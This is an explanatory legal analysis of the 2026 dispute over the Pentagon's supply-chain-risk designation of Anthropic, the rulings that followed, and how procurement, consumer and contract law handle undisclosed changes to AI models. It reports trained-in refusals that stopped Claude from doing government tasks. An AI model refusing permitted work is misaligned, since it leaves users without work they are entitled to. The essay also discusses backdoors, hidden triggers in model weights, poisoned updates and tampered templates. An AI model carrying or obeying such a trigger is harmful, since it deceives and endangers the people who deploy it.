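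On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formalised on 3 March. It rested on two statutes with different definitions of supply-chain risk:

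| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

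### What Anthropic could change after delivery

The government's account changed during the litigation. On 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". On 17 March he declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off. In his next declaration, a week later, he left this out and discussed only updates. By the time of the August ruling, the government was concerned that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

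Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut in California, that it hands over a fixed model and then cannot access, alter or shut it down, or read the department's prompts. Updating Claude means training a replacement, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before approving. A monitoring program in Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the program can't intervene. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two disputed bans, which existed only in the contract.

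Claude Gov resembles a downloaded model more than the hosted service that most deployers buy. Ordinary Claude customers don't have this protection, as Fable 5's hidden safeguards showed.

The two accounts are largely compatible. Anthropic couldn't change the copy already in use, but it determined how the next one would behave. The courts disagreed about what this meant in law, partly because they applied different statutes.

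### The two rulings

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which in her reading concerns covert acts, not open disagreement about contract terms. She reasoned that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, so this ability did not distinguish Anthropic. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

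Lin also doubted that the stated fear was genuine. Michael had prepared the risk assessment while negotiating with Anthropic, and the day after the designation became formal, he e-mailed the company about a new contract, writing "we are very close here". The record contained no discussion of milder measures, although the statute requires the Secretary to consider them. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

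The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) put more weight on what Anthropic trains into Claude. Anthropic admitted that it builds in restrictions, and the court noted that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. At least one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial model, not Claude Gov. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

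*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains how the majority interpreted the central term, "manipulate". The majority took it to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", which requires no bad motive, so it considered what Anthropic did regardless of why.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued it had no remote off switch. The court answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also accepted that the Secretary could make a clean break instead of examining every use of Claude by every contractor. It rejected the First Amendment claim because it found that the department had acted on Anthropic's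 refusal of a contract term, not on the company's views about regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the statute covers deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

The majority's reading treats very different kinds of override alike. Under it, a provider "manipulates" the product so as to "deny" a function whether it trains its model to refuse certain requests and publicly discloses this, or hides a trigger like SHIP's in the weights. A customer can plan around the disclosed restriction, because it knows the restriction exists and can buy another model. Henderson's reading distinguishes the two cases, and that distinction matters more to most deployers than whether the provider has any influence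 at all.

The government still had a reasonable practical concern. Thayer, who wrote a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Testing may not remove that uncertainty. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence that its tests would miss a planted weakness, but research on hidden triggers suggests they could. Every model the department might buy has this problem, including whichever one replaces Claude, so it is a reason to put limits outside the model and only a weak reason to exclude one company.

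At the oral argument in May, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could simply decline to buy the model if it didn't meet its needs, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. But Claude can also reach the department through its contractors' products. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, and there was no explanation in the record of why they would not.

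### Where the case stands

The appeals court's ruling leaves the designation under section 4713 in force. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, but held that they did not control the case under the broader one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

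The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse's reason is that since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive, but three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal. The government had already appealed Lin's preliminary order in April.

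### Federal procurement terms

The dispute began with a contract clause. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Such a clause prevents a supplier from forbidding lawful uses in its terms, but it doesn't show how the model will behave. A model can still refuse a lawful request because of its training, and a malicious supplier could sign the clause and deliver a model with a backdoor.

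Other federal terms deal more directly with changes. In its April 2025 memorandum M-25-22, the Office of Management and Budget asks civilian agencies buying AI to seek notice from vendors before new AI features are added to a system. A buyer that wants to control updates could add a right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one. The department already had similar control with Claude Gov, since it decided when to deploy each model.

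A designation also affects companies that only use the designated model. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's analysis, reports that government lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for unrelated work and, under a general licence, could even use it to write software for a national-security system. Those statements concerned the designation that Lin later set aside. After the appeals ruling on the other designation, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

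### Consumer law and undisclosed changes

Private deployers in the United States have no equivalent of a supply-chain designation, but Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that harm. The Commission has applied these rules to protect small businesses as well as individuals.

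Selling GPT-5 through a router but delivering a much smaller model is simple deception. Fable 5's hidden safeguards are harder to classify, because Anthropic disclosed the policy but not which answers it affected. A regulator could argue that a disclosure deep in a technical document doesn't correct the impression customers get from the product. Anthropic could reply that the affected customers were mostly specialists who read such documents.

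Published documents can also become evidence. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* warns that a system card creates legal exposure if it no longer matches the system, particularly if the company removed a safety feature it had disclosed without updating the card. It adds that a company that records a hazard and does nothing invites a failure-to-warn claim. This gives providers a reason to keep their documents current, but also to write less in them. A legal duty to disclose certain changes would limit the incentive to write less.

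EU law is more specific, but it protects the deployer's customers, not the deployer. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 covers companies that supply a digital service to consumers over time. Such a company may make changes beyond those needed to keep the service working as promised only if the contract gives a valid reason for them. It must tell consumers clearly about the changes and may not charge extra for them. If a change makes the service more than slightly worse, consumers can usually cancel. The tutor's company may therefore have to notify its students when a provider alters its model, even if the provider never told the company.

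### What the contracts promise

The company's protection against its suppliers comes mainly from its contracts, and standard terms offer little. They compare roughly as follows:

| Source of the model | Changes | Integrity | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by OpenAI or Anthropic | Dated model versions are meant to stay fixed, but the provider can alter the surrounding service | No warranty that replies are correct | Generally capped at the fees of the past 12 months |
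| Open weights under the Apache 2.0 licence | The downloaded copy stays as it is | No warranty, but anyone who passes on changed files must mark them as changed | None, except where the law requires it |
| Commercial router | The router can usually change its models and routes | Usually no warranty for models that other companies run | Usually a low cap |
| Anonymous reseller | Often no written promise | Often no written promise | Nobody to sue in practice |

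Suppose the tutor's company pays a hosted provider $3,000 a month, which puts the cap at about $36,000. If an unannounced change breaks the tutor and 200 schools each demand a $1,000 refund, the company owes $200,000 and can recover less than a fifth of it, even if it proves the provider was at fault. It may recover nothing, because the provider never promised that the model would keep giving hints instead of full solutions.

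A large customer can negotiate for notice of changes to the provider's classifiers and hidden instructions, access to logs after an incident, and a higher liability cap for deliberate interference. A small customer generally has to accept the standard terms or use another provider.

A volunteer who changes the template of a model under the Apache licence and passes the model on without a notice of the change breaks the licence. But the rights belong to the original provider, which has lost nothing and has little reason to sue. The deployer has no contract that would oblige the provider to act.

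Liability caps may not protect a supplier that causes harm on purpose. German law, for example, doesn't let a party exclude in advance liability for its own intentional acts. A router operator that inserts malicious code could face an unlimited claim if the deployer can prove which company in the chain inserted it. Under the Product Liability Directive, no contract can take away the injured family's claim, so the tutor's company can't apply its supplier's cap to its customers' claims.

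### Accountability across a chain

*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) explains why responsibility is hard to assign in such arrangements. Older work on accountability often dealt with many people inside one organisation. In a supply chain, separate organisations contribute to a result that none of them fully controls, and the links between them keep changing. Each organisation can see only part of the chain, up to a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon". The paper also stresses that a few large companies supply many of the others and can set the terms.

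The altered template fits this argument only in part. One person changed one file, so the cause is not spread among many parties, and anyone who compares the file with the original can find the change. EU law also gives the family a clear party to claim from, but it gives neither the family nor the company a way to reach the volunteer. It instead makes the company pay for what it failed to check. This is fair to the family, and reasonably fair to the company because the check takes minutes.

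The argument is stronger for a chain of routers. Suppose a reseller, an aggregator and a commercial router all handled the tutor's reply before the program acted on it and deleted the photos. Each could say that it passed the reply on unchanged. Without signed replies or trustworthy logs, neither the family nor the tutor's company could show which intermediary was lying. The company would still have to pay for the photos, but no inexpensive inspection would have revealed the problem in advance. Its realistic choices would have been to avoid the routers or to deny the tutor permission to delete files.

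Signatures, reproducible builds and bills of materials let a party see more of the supply chain, so a law requiring them would make responsibility easier to trace. The EU's due-diligence duty for components is a step in this direction, but it will not apply until December 2027 and does not cover pure web services.

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had more power than almost any other buyer and could threaten Anthropic's business with other companies, but it still couldn't make Anthropic accept its terms. The Pentagon's own testing and control over deployment protected it against unannounced changes better than its threats did. A smaller deployer can get some of the same protection by running a fixed copy of an open-weight model.
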